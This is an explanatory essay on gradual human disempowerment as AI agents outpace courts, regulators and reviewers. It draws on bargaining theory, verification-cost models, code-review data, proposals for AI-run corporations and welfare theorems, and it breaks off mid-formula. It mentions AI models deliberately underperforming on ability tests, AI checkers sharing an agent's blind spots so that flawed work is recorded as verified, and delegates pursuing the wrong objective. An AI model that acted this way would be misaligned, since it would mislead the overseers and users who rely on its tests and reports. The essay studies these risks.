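# Human disempowerment in an economy where AI agents outpace human institutions

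## What disempowerment means and where human bargaining power comes from

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and can act in markets, such as by buying, selling or negotiating. Markets depend on institutions, which are the bodies and rules that govern exchange and settle disputes, such as courts, regulators, auditors, legislatures and contract law. These institutions work at the pace of the people who staff them. A court takes months to hear a dispute, and an auditor looks at a sample of last year's accounts. If agents act faster and better than these institutions, what bargaining power do people still have?

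This shortfall, the capacity gap, is the amount by which an agent's ability at a task exceeds what the governing institutions can check or answer. The formal definition of a superintelligent economy builds on this gap. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define a similar quantity, AI capability minus society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt AI, and acknowledge that neither term has an agreed unit. They add that a widening gap does not prove that control has failed, because the safeguards may have been stronger than necessary to begin with.

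### Influence and living standards

Disempowerment is a lasting loss of people's effective influence over their own lives and over society. Sienicki and Sienicki define its permanent form as humanity losing meaningful influence over the long-run course of civilisation, along with every realistic way of getting it back, and this could happen amid material prosperity. Handing work to machines does not meet that definition by itself. Someone who lets an agent manage their savings, but can inspect the results, dismiss the agent and hire another, still has effective influence over their savings.

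*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of economic disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and purchasing power, and may even gain, but their share of economic influence shrinks. For example, if people start out earning all the income in an economy, and their total income triples while the economy grows thirtyfold, their share falls to a tenth. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy's measured output is high.

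Kulveit and colleagues grant that a culture made mostly by AI, but still aimed at human audiences, would not be obviously bad in itself. They give two reasons why people should still mind having a shrinking share of the economy. The first is that people would lose the power to direct resources to ends of their own choosing. The second is that a small enough share can eventually lower their standard of living. Land, energy and raw materials do not grow with the rest of the economy, so people with a shrinking share can be outbid for them, however cheap films and software become. Producers may also stop maintaining supply chains for human goods once human customers make up very little of demand.

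Income statistics also don't measure autonomy, the power to choose, to refuse and to form one's own views. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, made part of this measurable. It defines a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This definition does not depend on wealth, so a millionaire can be more disempowered than a prisoner who sees their situation clearly and acts on their own values.

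The team used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI company Anthropic's assistant. Fewer than one in a thousand showed severe potential for this kind of harm. That rate is low, but it comes from one company's product, and the researchers mostly could not observe whether harm followed. A result more relevant to bargaining came from a separate set of conversations that users had rated, in which those with moderate or severe potential received more approval than average. If people like the exchanges that weaken their judgment, their satisfaction is a poor way to detect the harm.

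### How a bargain divides the gains

A party's bargaining position is what it can expect to get from a deal, given what each side has if no deal is made. What a party gets by walking away is its outside option. The usual way to predict the outcome of bargaining comes from the mathematician John Nash. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill and full knowledge of each other's preferences, and asked what the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each. He required that no other agreement be better for both, that a symmetrical situation produce a symmetrical result, and that removing options the two would not have chosen leave their choice unchanged. The only rule that meets all of these conditions is that the parties choose the agreement with the largest product of their gains, each measured from the no-deal outcome.

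A worker and a firm can make a deal worth 100. Without it, the worker gets 20 and the firm gets 10. If the worker's pay is x, the rule picks x = 55, which maximises (x − 20) × (90 − x). This splits the gain from the deal equally. The deal creates 100 − 20 − 10 = 70 more than the two would have separately, and the worker gets half of that on top of the original 20, or 20 + 35 = 55.

Suppose an AI system can now do most of what the worker did, so the firm's outside option rises to 70. The worker is as skilled as before and the deal is still worth 100, but the gain from it has shrunk to 10, and the worker gets 25. Once the firm's outside option passes 80, there is no gain left to share, so the two sides make no deal.

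The example treats outside options as the starting point from which each side counts its gains. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this naive. They analysed bargaining as a sequence of strategic moves and predicted that outside options would have no effect on the final deal unless a bargainer would actually go elsewhere. In their experiment, this prediction performed well against the conventional one. If neither side in the example earns anything while talks continue, the two split the 100 equally, and an outside option matters only when it is worth more than 50.

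| Firm's outside option | Worker's pay, gains counted from outside options | Worker's pay, outside options only as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 50 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 70 | 25 | 30 |
| 80 | 20 | 20 |
| above 80 | no deal | no deal |

In the middle column, every improvement in the firm's alternative lowers the worker's pay by half the value of that improvement. In the right-hand column, pay stays the same until the firm's alternative reaches 50, then falls by the full value of each further improvement, ending at the same level as in the middle column. If the right-hand column is closer to how people bargain, steady pay through years of AI progress would be weak evidence that workers are safe.

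Nash's assumption of equal skill also fails if one side negotiates through a much better agent. Later theorists handled unequal skill by giving each side a weight that determines its share of the gain. If the firm gets nine tenths of the gain in the original example, the worker gets 27 instead of 55, even though neither side's outside option has changed.

### What gives people leverage

Whatever the weights, the rule guarantees the worker only 20, and that 20 does not depend on what the worker earned before AI arrived. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) extends this point to humanity as a whole, using a model in which the human population bargains with the AI population. If they fail to agree, humans do not necessarily return to life before AI, because AI systems may by then be outbidding them for land, energy and materials. A bargain can therefore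 be peaceful, efficient and acceptable to both sides and still leave people worse off than if AI had never existed.

Mohseni finds two sources of leverage that could prevent this when the AI has no concern for human welfare: the AI needs something that people supply, or people can impose costs on it if talks fail. Let x be the share of all resources that people need in order to be as well off as before AI. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without human help, and γ the fraction that people could make it lose in a conflict. The AI will accept leaving people better off than before only if

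x < (1 − θ) + γ.

The share of resources that people need, x, falls as AI makes resources more productive in human hands. In the functional form Mohseni uses for his calculations, a fivefold rise in productivity means people need only a fifth of the resources. An AI that could produce 70 per cent of its output without people would still gain enough from their help to give up that fifth. An AI that could produce 90 per cent alone would not, unless people could also threaten more than a tenth of its output. Even when the condition holds, people may get less than they need if the AI bargains hard enough.

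The AI's capability does not appear in the condition, so a vastly more capable AI that still depended on people would have to give them something in return for their help. The pessimistic conclusion also requires that, as AI improves, it depends less on people and the losses they can impose on it shrink in relative terms. Mohseni openly assumes both. He also concedes that if an AI could get everything it wanted without touching what people have, they would be no worse off than before.

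Supplying a needed input protects people only if no one else can supply it. If an AI, or its owner, can buy the same input from any of several identical groups of people, the groups undercut one another until each receives no more than it would get without a deal. Control over a scarce input such as advanced chips would therefore protect whoever holds the chips, and everyone else would depend on how the holders chose to treat them.

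Mohseni's model can treat AI systems as a bargaining party, even though people own them, because it requires only that they behave as if they pursue goals. If AI systems remain tools, the other party is the people who control them, and the arithmetic is the same. For most people, in the near term, this second reading is probably more realistic.

### The gradual disempowerment thesis

A two-party model shows when leverage runs out, but not how a society would let that happen. Kulveit and colleagues describe how it would, and contrast their account with the more familiar scenario in which an AI system suddenly seizes control. Their account doesn't require AI systems to scheme or seek power.

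Kulveit and colleagues start with what works tolerably well today. Someone in a rich country can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, agronomists, shippers and baristas all work for pay, and the customer has money mainly from doing work that somebody else needs. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. People influence this system deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott or choose one product over another. They also influence it without trying, because firms need workers and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this implicit influence matters more than the deliberate kind, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

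AI could close that channel by doing the work itself. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people to move on to more complex ones, whereas AI may compete across nearly all cognitive work. Competition pushes decision-makers toward less human involvement. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses ground to a rival that does not. Employers face minimum wages, safety standards and social contributions when they hire people, but few equivalents when they use AI systems. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes them easier to replace. Governments worry about falling behind other governments. Each choice can be sensible for the person making it, and each AI system may do exactly what its owner asked.

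Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies can't simply rely on checks and balances, such as the state regulating the economy and voters disciplining the state, because the more powerful system can influence the one meant to check it. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape policy and public opinion. Fixing one weakness can also create another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, it addresses the loss of wages, but citizens then depend on a state that no longer depends on them, as in "rentier states" that live on oil revenue. Culture also loses a safeguard. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep it in circulation without human believers.

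They describe an end point at which humanity cannot command resources or influence outcomes, and they think extinction could plausibly follow. They nonetheless think intervention is possible, though they know of no concrete plan that would work and expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

The incentives Kulveit and colleagues describe are familiar, and the historical cases show that each mechanism can operate. It is much harder to establish whether the mechanisms together would permanently disempower people. No society has ever run without human labour, so nobody can observe how much of today's good behaviour by firms and states comes from needing people and how much from law, habit or conviction. Kulveit and colleagues attribute most of it to need. If law and conviction matter more than they suppose, the slide would be slower and easier to stop.

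### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes the disempowerment thesis from a sociological perspective, along with a similar scenario by the researcher Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms accumulate until society collapses. Jedlička argues that both remain technologically deterministic because they assume that technology advances and society yields to it. In his reading, both also assume that feedback loops only make things worse, that the public is passive, and that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

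Jedlička argues that history has rarely gone like that. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly over AI. The workers AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may organise more effectively than weavers could. People also tend to push back when they feel that someone is taking away a freedom, a reaction psychologists call reactance. Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and to different ends in the United States, China and the European Union because their institutions differ so much. He coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of transformative AI provokes a social response strong enough to redirect the technology.

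This seriously weakens the claim that disempowerment would be smooth and worldwide. Kulveit and colleagues discuss revolution mainly to explain how an AI-equipped security force would prevent it, and they say little about the conflicts that might come before such a force existed. But Jedlička's own cases also show the limits of resistance. He notes that the direct impact of the machine-breakers was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers lose output when people stay home, so they depend on the leverage that workers would lose if AI replaced them.

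Timing probably matters most. Resistance could win binding terms while firms and governments still need people, but the same resistance might win very little a decade after they have stopped needing anyone. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some states hold back, the strongest economies may end up in the states whose people have the least say. Differences between countries therefore help only if the cautious states can keep up economically. Jedlička, who does not claim to have refuted the thesis, accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out.

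### Agents in late 2026 and what people hold against them

AI agents that act for ordinary users are already a mass-market product. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), an October article on gradual disempowerment, opens by noting that big technology companies release new AI assistants almost daily, including Meta's Muse, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's dots. Sharma and colleagues found that some users let an assistant script their romantic messages word for word, then immediately returned for the next instruction. Mohseni used Claude for mathematical analysis, literature review and drafting in a paper on how long human leverage will last. Researchers can also get language models to deliberately underperform on ability tests, which matters for any institution that relies on such tests.

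Against agents like these, people have several kinds of leverage. Institutions that can verify claims and enforce promises deter cheating. A free choice carries information, because someone who could have refused must have expected to gain. Bargaining skill, whether their own or that of an agent working for them, determines how much of the gain they get. Labour gives them something to withhold for as long as others need it. Capital provides income whether or not anyone needs their work, provided that their property is secure against parties strong enough to take it. Political rights let them change the rules for all the other bargains.

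## How far AI agents can exceed what institutions can check

Courts and regulators can protect people's bargains only if they can tell when someone has broken the rules and act in time. Sienicki and Sienicki use subtraction to measure the gap between what AI agents can do and what institutions can check, but there is no agreed unit for it. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) avoids this problem by using a ratio and considering one kind of task at a time.

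### A threshold for the capacity gap

Perrier considers classes of tasks that matter to institutions, such as verifying a claim, responding to an event or enforcing a rule. For each class D, let κ_A(D) be an AI agent's verified capability within the time the institutions have to respond, and κ_I(D) the institutions' own capacity in that time. Someone fixes a threshold λ, greater than 1, in advance. The agent substantially exceeds institutional capacity if, for at least one class,

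κ_A(D) > λ × κ_I(D).

Perrier calls an economy superintelligent if it contains at least one such agent.

Suppose a regulator can review 500 permit applications a month, and an AI agent can prepare 10,000 in the same time, each plausible enough that only a proper review would reveal a fault. The ratio is 20, so if the threshold is 2, this is easily an economy where AI agents outpace human institutions. Applications written can be compared with reviews completed only because each application needs one review.

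If the regulator reads every application, one month's applications take 20 months, and honest applicants wait with the rest. It could instead read 500 at random, or one in twenty. If a false application earns its sender 1,000, the expected fine outweighs the gain only when the fine is above 20,000. In general, the fine must exceed the gain multiplied by the ratio of applications to reviews. As that ratio grows, the regulator can maintain deterrence by raising fines, but only up to what the law allows and the offender can pay. This assumes that a review catches every false application and that the regulator can find the sender.

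### Would high-speed trading count?

Because one class of tasks is enough, some existing markets may already qualify. Trading software can place and cancel an order in far less than a second, and no official can judge an order that quickly. If the task is to judge orders before they execute, the ratio therefore passes any reasonable threshold. In the 2010 Flash Crash, interacting algorithms and one large sell order drained liquidity from the US stock market within minutes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) cites the crash as a small precursor of larger failures.

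A different choice of task or time window gives a different answer. Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, so institutions can do some tasks at machine speed. If the task is to punish manipulation, investigators have years to do it and can work from trading records. Perrier fixes the threshold in advance but lets whoever applies the definition choose the class of tasks and the time window, so a determined analyst could probably find a qualifying task in any modern economy. Much of the software of 2010 also followed fixed rules, so it is debatable whether it would count as an AI agent.

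Meeting Perrier's definition does not imply harm, and Perrier doesn't claim it does. High-speed trading is decades old, and ordinary shareholders still own their shares. The definition identifies the economies covered by a theorem about when markets can deliver a chosen outcome. The theorem separately requires any conduct that looks compliant in the institution's data to either leave people as well off as compliance would or be detectable as a breach. A market could exceed the threshold and still meet this condition if later audits exposed breaches that nobody could stop at the time.

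The definition can also miss an overload, because it compares institutions with one agent at a time. If twenty agents each prepare 500 applications, each has a ratio of 1 and none meets the definition, though the regulator faces the same 10,000 applications. It is unsettled whether these count as twenty agents or as twenty copies of one agent. Because Perrier counts only verified capability, the gap would also look smaller if an agent deliberately underperformed on tests, and the institutions worst at testing would tend to record the smallest gaps.

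### Why checking stays expensive

Perrier's ratio describes a gap at one moment, and Catalini and colleagues model why that gap would widen. They order all the tasks in the economy from the easiest to automate (i = 0) to the hardest (i = 1). In the simplest version, automating task i costs i/K, where K combines computing power with accumulated knowledge. Firms automate a task once that cost falls below w, the wage of a person doing it. As K grows, firms automate harder tasks.

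Checking the result costs

w × t / S.

Here t is the feedback latency, the time it takes to find out whether a piece of work is sound. Some programming errors show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent. Whoever vouches for the work is responsible for it throughout that time, so a long delay makes checking expensive even if reading the work takes an hour. S is accumulated human experience, which lets an expert spot problems early. Firms pay for a check only if it costs less than a budget, B, which depends partly on what a failure would cost them.

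Suppose w and B are both 1. Feedback takes from zero to ten years, with all delays equally common and unrelated to how hard a task is to automate. If K is 0.6 and S is 5, AI is cheaper than people for 60 of every 100 tasks, and people can afford to check 50 of every 100, those with delays under five years. Then K rises to 0.9 and S falls to 4.

| Tasks in every 100 | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
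| AI is cheaper than people | 60 | 90 |
| People can afford to check the result | 50 | 40 |
| AI is cheaper, and checking is affordable | 30 | 36 |
| AI is cheaper, and checking is unaffordable | 30 | 54 |
| Gap (first row minus second) | 10 | 50 |

Safe automation grows in this example, but unchecked automation grows much faster. The last row is what Catalini and colleagues call the measurability gap. At first it understates the problem, because the gap of 10 is the 30 tasks that AI does cheaply and nobody can afford to check, minus the 20 that people can check but AI can't yet do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and identify the fourth row as the source of the risk.

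Experience falls in their model because people acquire it by doing routine work, which firms hand to AI. Long-run experience equals the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, divided by the rate at which skills fade, so cutting that time by a fifth eventually cuts experience by a fifth. Experts also turn their knowledge into training data whenever they correct an AI system, and refusing does them little good if a competitor will sell the same knowledge. Hiring better checkers may not help, since the pay of top experts can rise faster than their speed.

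### Who pays for unchecked work

A firm that pays for only part of the damage it causes has reason to skip checks that society would want. If a check costs $30 and an unchecked job has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10,000 of damage, the expected damage is $100, so the check is worth its cost. But if the firm would have to pay for only a fifth of the damage, its own expected loss is $20, and it saves money by not checking. Customers and bystanders bear the other $80.

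Catalini and colleagues express the total exposure as

(1 − τ) × (1 − v) × L,

where L is the amount of work that agents do, v is the share of it that people can verify, and τ runs from 0 to 1 according to how well the agents' behaviour matches what people intended. With 1,000 units of work, v at 0.6 and τ at 0.9, the exposure is 40. One of their remedies is a cap on exposure. If society would tolerate only 20, the firm could deploy 500 units until it verified more or its agents improved. The practical difficulty is that a regulator would need to know τ, and unverified work is where τ is hardest to observe.

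Firms can use AI to check the work of AI agents, at a cost that falls with the cost of computing, but the checker may make the same mistakes as the agent. If an agent makes errors in 10 jobs out of 100 and an independent checker misses a tenth of them, one bad job gets through. If the checker shares all the agent's mistakes, all ten get through, and the firm's records show every job as verified. Catalini and colleagues assume that the overlap between the agent's and checker's mistakes is large but do not measure it. A firm might reduce the overlap by getting its checker from a different developer.

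Most of their other remedies change a quantity in the model. Strict liability and compulsory insurance make the firm face more of the expected damage of 100, which raises B. Monitoring tools and tamper-evident records of what an agent did shorten t. Simulated practice raises S by replacing some of the lost apprenticeship. Catalini and colleagues also propose designing agents to fall back on cautious behaviour when nobody can check them with confidence.

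Liability also affects bargaining power, because only firms with large reserves can guarantee an agent's work. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect high-quality checking to concentrate in a few of these firms, leaving everyone else with unguaranteed automation.

The model's pessimistic conclusion follows partly from its definitions. Catalini and colleagues count agent work as productive only if it has been verified. They also reclassify a check as execution once it is routine enough for a machine to run, as software tests are, so "verification" includes only the checks that machines can't do. How much important work is too costly to check, and how often unchecked work goes wrong, are empirical questions.

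### What happened when output doubled

Software companies provide good evidence because they record who reviewed each change to their code and whether anyone later undid it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI within a year. It measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they are accepted. Between early 2025 and April 2026, pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The main estimate is that AI use accounts for a rise of about 46 per cent, and that the remaining increase reflects changes across the whole company.

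The total volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written human comment from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Yet developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and later fixes also stayed flat.

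This is evidence that unchecked work isn't worthless, but weaker evidence that it was sound. A reversal records only a fault that somebody has noticed, a security flaw can stay hidden for years, and AI wrote most of the code only toward the end of the study. Although the shares fell, people did check more, but far too little to keep pace. On He and colleagues' figures, the number of pull requests that received a written human comment rose by roughly two thirds, while the number that did not roughly quadrupled. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with no limits on its developers' use of AI tools.

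Open-source projects show a similar drift. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations and found that people other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those that did. Weighting the results by contributor removed this difference, which suggests that it depends more on who submits the code than on whether AI helped write it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests from people working with AI closed without any explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

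Automated review has not clearly relieved the pressure on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) draws on interviews and a survey, and 89 per cent of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the code they review are valid. The results do not suggest that AI review eliminates the problem of volume, but they are correlations, and teams with too much to review may be the ones that turn to AI reviewers.

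### Where machines can do the checking

Code can be checked with tests, but there is no such test for which of two AI safety research proposals is better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied how well AI models make that judgment. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched experienced researchers' preferences on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even the best result is hard to tell from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, when the two proposals answered different questions.

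Researchers scoring the proposals agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time before discussing them. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after they talked in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgments, and to 77 per cent when the close calls were also dropped. An institution that has to rule on questions like these can't leave out the close calls, and it is short of the expert time that discussion takes.

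Mathematics is much easier to check. A person or an AI system can write a proof in a language called Lean, and a computer program can verify every step. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents Lean as an answer to a "trust bottleneck" in a field where nobody can personally verify everything. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, an AI system that translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and writes the proof, which a separate checker verifies. Ken Ono, the founding mathematician of Axiom, the company that built the system, says that when given an open research problem, it has in some cases produced a complete, machine-verified proof on its own in about 24 hours.

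When a program can check proofs, the work of checking them falls along with the work of producing them. Blind spots shared by the checker and the AI system matter much less, because the checker applies fixed rules and does not share the system's training. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people intended. This may be quick for a theorem, but in law it is often most of the work. A program can confirm that a delivery arrived by Friday, but deciding whether the seller misled the buyer depends on words, such as "misled", that nobody has turned into exact rules.

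Courts and regulators face both kinds of question, but none of these measurements comes from a court or regulator. Catalini and colleagues mention automated lawsuits only as an illustration, with no figures. Public bodies could copy some of what the software company did by adding reviewers and letting machines screen the easy cases. But a court can't easily undo an eviction the way a developer can reverse a bad change the next day. It also generally has to accept filings from the public, while a company can decide who submits code. Approving a small code change without comment may be fine, but deciding a case that way would deny the litigant a proper hearing.

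### Finding someone to hold responsible

Random checks backed by heavy fines let an overloaded regulator enforce rules at low cost, but only if it can find someone to fine. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a householder who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls, because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

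The first requirement is to tie each agent's actions to a person, which Arbel and colleagues call thin identity. Without it, victims have nobody to sue and governments can't enforce licensing rules. Owners who fear liability have an incentive to keep their agents hard to trace, and a new copy of an agent costs far less than a stolen human identity. Arbel and colleagues compare the remedy to rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities.

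They argue that holding people liable is not enough. An owner may be abroad, bankrupt or dead, and even a careful, solvent owner can't watch every decision without losing the benefit of delegating. When a shop employee commits a murder, the law punishes the employee, who could most easily have prevented it, whether or not it also holds the employer liable. On this view, AI agents need incentives of their own. That requires "thick identity", which means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did the harm. They assume only that AI systems act to protect the resources their goals depend on, not that the systems are conscious.

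The proposal is an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts and be sued. Each of its actions would need a digital certificate. The owner would first give a certificate to a managing AI, which could then pass on limited powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. A public registry would let the other party to a deal confirm that an agent had the authority it claimed. Arbel and colleagues expect each check to take 100 to 300 milliseconds, fast enough for most commerce but not for high-speed trading.

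The state would not have to work out which AI systems share goals. An A-corp would hold the money and computing power that its managing AI needed, so the manager would have reason to avoid fines and to share control only with systems that pursued the same ends. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. This is a prediction, since A-corps do not yet exist, and a badly run A-corp may harm other people before it fails.

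Arbel and colleagues think registration would have to become compulsory, because some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle, never chose to deal with it, and some businesses would rather not know whom they are dealing with. The law might therefore make businesses share liability if they fail to check an agent's credentials. The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki favours banning algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would be useful mostly for crime. Arbel and colleagues reject this view.

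A-corps would make the fines in the permit example easier to collect, but only up to what each A-corp owned. A fine of 20,000 would do little to deter an A-corp with assets of 5,000 unless its owners had to pay the rest. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, and they expect cautious customers to avoid A-corps with little money. Neither safeguard helps someone who isn't a customer and is harmed by an A-corp whose owner was careful, so the proposal probably needs the compulsory insurance that Catalini and colleagues recommend. A registry also wouldn't review any of the 10,000 applications.

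### Would AI-run companies speed up disempowerment?

If A-corps succeed, they will accumulate wealth, which could hasten the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Arbel and colleagues reply that AI will earn a growing share of income in any case, and that without A-corps much of that income may go to the few companies that own the technology. They add that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and that these taxes might distort behaviour less than taxes on people do, since AI systems may have no leisure to choose over work. They also suggest political responses to other kinds of disempowerment. For example, voters could bar AI from critical sectors or let an A-corp grow only as it built up a record of trustworthy conduct.

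This is a good argument against leaving agents anonymous, because a government can't tax or fine an owner it can't find. It is a weaker argument for letting AI systems run companies, because a registry that tied every agent to a person would be enough to make taxes and fines possible. A-corps add a pool of assets under AI management, which is worth accepting only if penalties on people alone can't control the agents. The reply also depends on voters and tax authorities keeping their power. A-corps could use their profits to shape the rules, as tobacco companies did, and could go to court in their own names.

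## When market exchange no longer shows that people are better off

When people freely accept a deal they could have turned down, they presumably expect to gain from it, even if courts and regulators can't keep up with AI agents. Economists rely heavily on this inference because it lets them conclude from voluntary trade, without measuring anyone's happiness, that a market has made people better off. But it assumes that people make their own choices, from preferences that are their own, and know what they are buying. If an AI agent chooses for people, persuades them, or can forge the evidence of quality, a completed sale is much weaker evidence that they are better off.

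### What the two welfare theorems guarantee

An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient when no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. According to the first fundamental theorem of welfare economics, a competitive market in equilibrium is Pareto efficient. In *General Equilibrium in a Pure Exchange Economy*, the MIT economist David Autor lists four conditions for this theorem to hold: trades have no side effects on other people, no buyer or seller has the power to move prices, trading uses up no resources, and everyone is fully informed about the goods.

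The proof uses budget arithmetic. Suppose Ann has 60 to spend and Ben has 40, and each buys the best bundle of goods they can afford, so that everything in the economy is worth 100 at market prices. Now suppose another allocation would make Ann better off without hurting Ben. Ann's new bundle must cost more than 60, or she would have bought it already. Ben's must cost at least 40, because if he could have had an equally good bundle for 39, he would have bought it and spent the remaining 1 on something extra. Together the new bundles cost more than 100. But firms already produce the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't supply both bundles.

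Autor adds that nobody ends up worse off than when they started, because anyone can refuse to trade and keep what they have. The starting point is what people own when trading begins. As in Mohseni's bargaining model, it is not their lives before AI. A translator whose skill has lost its market value can gain from every trade she makes and still be far poorer than she was a year earlier.

An efficient outcome can also be unfair. Autor points out that if one person starts out owning everything and another owns nothing, the outcome is efficient, since any transfer would hurt the owner. The second theorem addresses this problem. It adds the assumption that preferences are convex, which roughly means that people like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one. A government can then reach any Pareto efficient allocation by redistributing what people own and leaving the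 rest to the market. The transfers must be lump sums, meaning that nobody can change what they pay or receive by behaving differently.

Stiglitz (1991) explains in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* that if the second welfare theorem applies, concentrated wealth is no argument against capitalism, because the government can tax and redistribute without taking over any firms. Proposals to let AI agents run much of the economy and share the proceeds, such as Arbel and colleagues' suggestion of taxing AI-run companies, depend on something like this theorem holding.

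### Welfare that depends on rights

Both theorems take people's tastes as given. Stiglitz remarks that economists make it a dogma not to ask how tastes are formed. In an April 2026 paper on the first theorem, Perrier identifies another background assumption, that whoever makes a choice is also the one whose welfare counts, and that everything else in the economy is a tool. Because AI systems can separate making a choice from having welfare that counts, Perrier assigns each system one of four roles before trading starts.

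A tool's technology determines what it does, and it has no welfare. A delegate makes choices on behalf of a person, its principal, and its objective may differ from the principal's welfare. An "agent", in Perrier's sense, is an AI system whose welfare counts because it makes its own economic decisions. A welfare subject is an AI system whose welfare counts because, for example, it is sentient, whether or not it makes economic decisions. Market power alone does not make an AI system's welfare count, so a delegate could dominate an industry and still be a delegate. Human welfare always counts. Perrier does not claim that any existing AI system has welfare.

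Perrier then writes each person's welfare as

W(x, r, s),

where x is the goods they consume, r the rights that protect their autonomy and s the institutions around them. Suppose two people have the same income and the same AI assistant, but only one of them may inspect its decisions and dismiss it. A measure based on goods alone would rate them equally well off, while W can differ. Perrier gives two reasons for including rights. People value freedom for its own sake, and satisfying a preference that someone else has implanted is not as good for a person as satisfying one they formed themselves.

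Perrier proves that, under this definition of welfare, a market equilibrium is efficient if seven conditions hold. The right-hand column below gives an invented example of how each condition might fail.

| Condition | A way it could fail |
|---|---|
| Society settles whose welfare counts before trading starts | A court rules mid-year that some AI systems have interests of their own |
| Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | Nobody sells or protects the option of dealing with a human official |
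| Each delegate pursues its principal's welfare, or some added cost corrects its choices | A shopping assistant favours brands that its training data praised |
| Nobody can reshape another's beliefs or preferences without compensation or regulation | A firm designs its product to make customers dependent |
| Prices reflect each good's origin, quality and alignment, and who is liable for it | Buyers can't tell genuine certificates from fakes |
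| Everyone takes prices as given and gets the best bundle they can afford | One AI company is large enough to set prices |
| A small, purchasable change could always make each person better off | An AI system whose welfare counts already has all it can use |

The proof uses the same budget arithmetic. Ann's and Ben's bundles now contain rights as well as goods, and a delegate's spending counts as its principal's spending. Rights that the law assigns or protects stay the same in every allocation being compared. Any allocation that everyone liked at least as much as the market outcome, and someone liked more, would again cost more than the value of what the economy can produce. If every AI system is a tool, rights don't vary and checking is perfect, the theorem reduces to the classical one.

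Some of these conditions assume that most of the problem is already solved. For example, to correct a delegate that strays from its principal's preferences, the added cost must lead it to choose a bundle the principal would have chosen, and the theorem gives no method for finding such a cost. The conclusion also holds only for a given set of institutions. Perrier acknowledges that an allocation can be efficient under one set but worse than what another set would allow.

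### A delegate with the wrong objective

Perrier's first example of failure is an AI that makes purchases for a person and has learned that person's wishes from noisy feedback. Suppose Ann's assistant is choosing her health insurance. Plan A is worth 100 to her and plan B is worth 81. The assistant scores A at 90 and B at 91, so it buys B, which is worth 19 less to her.

Perrier gives an upper limit on such losses. Let D be the divergence, the delegate's score for a bundle minus what the bundle is worth to the principal. Then

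loss ≤ D(chosen) − D(best) ≤ 2 × largest divergence,

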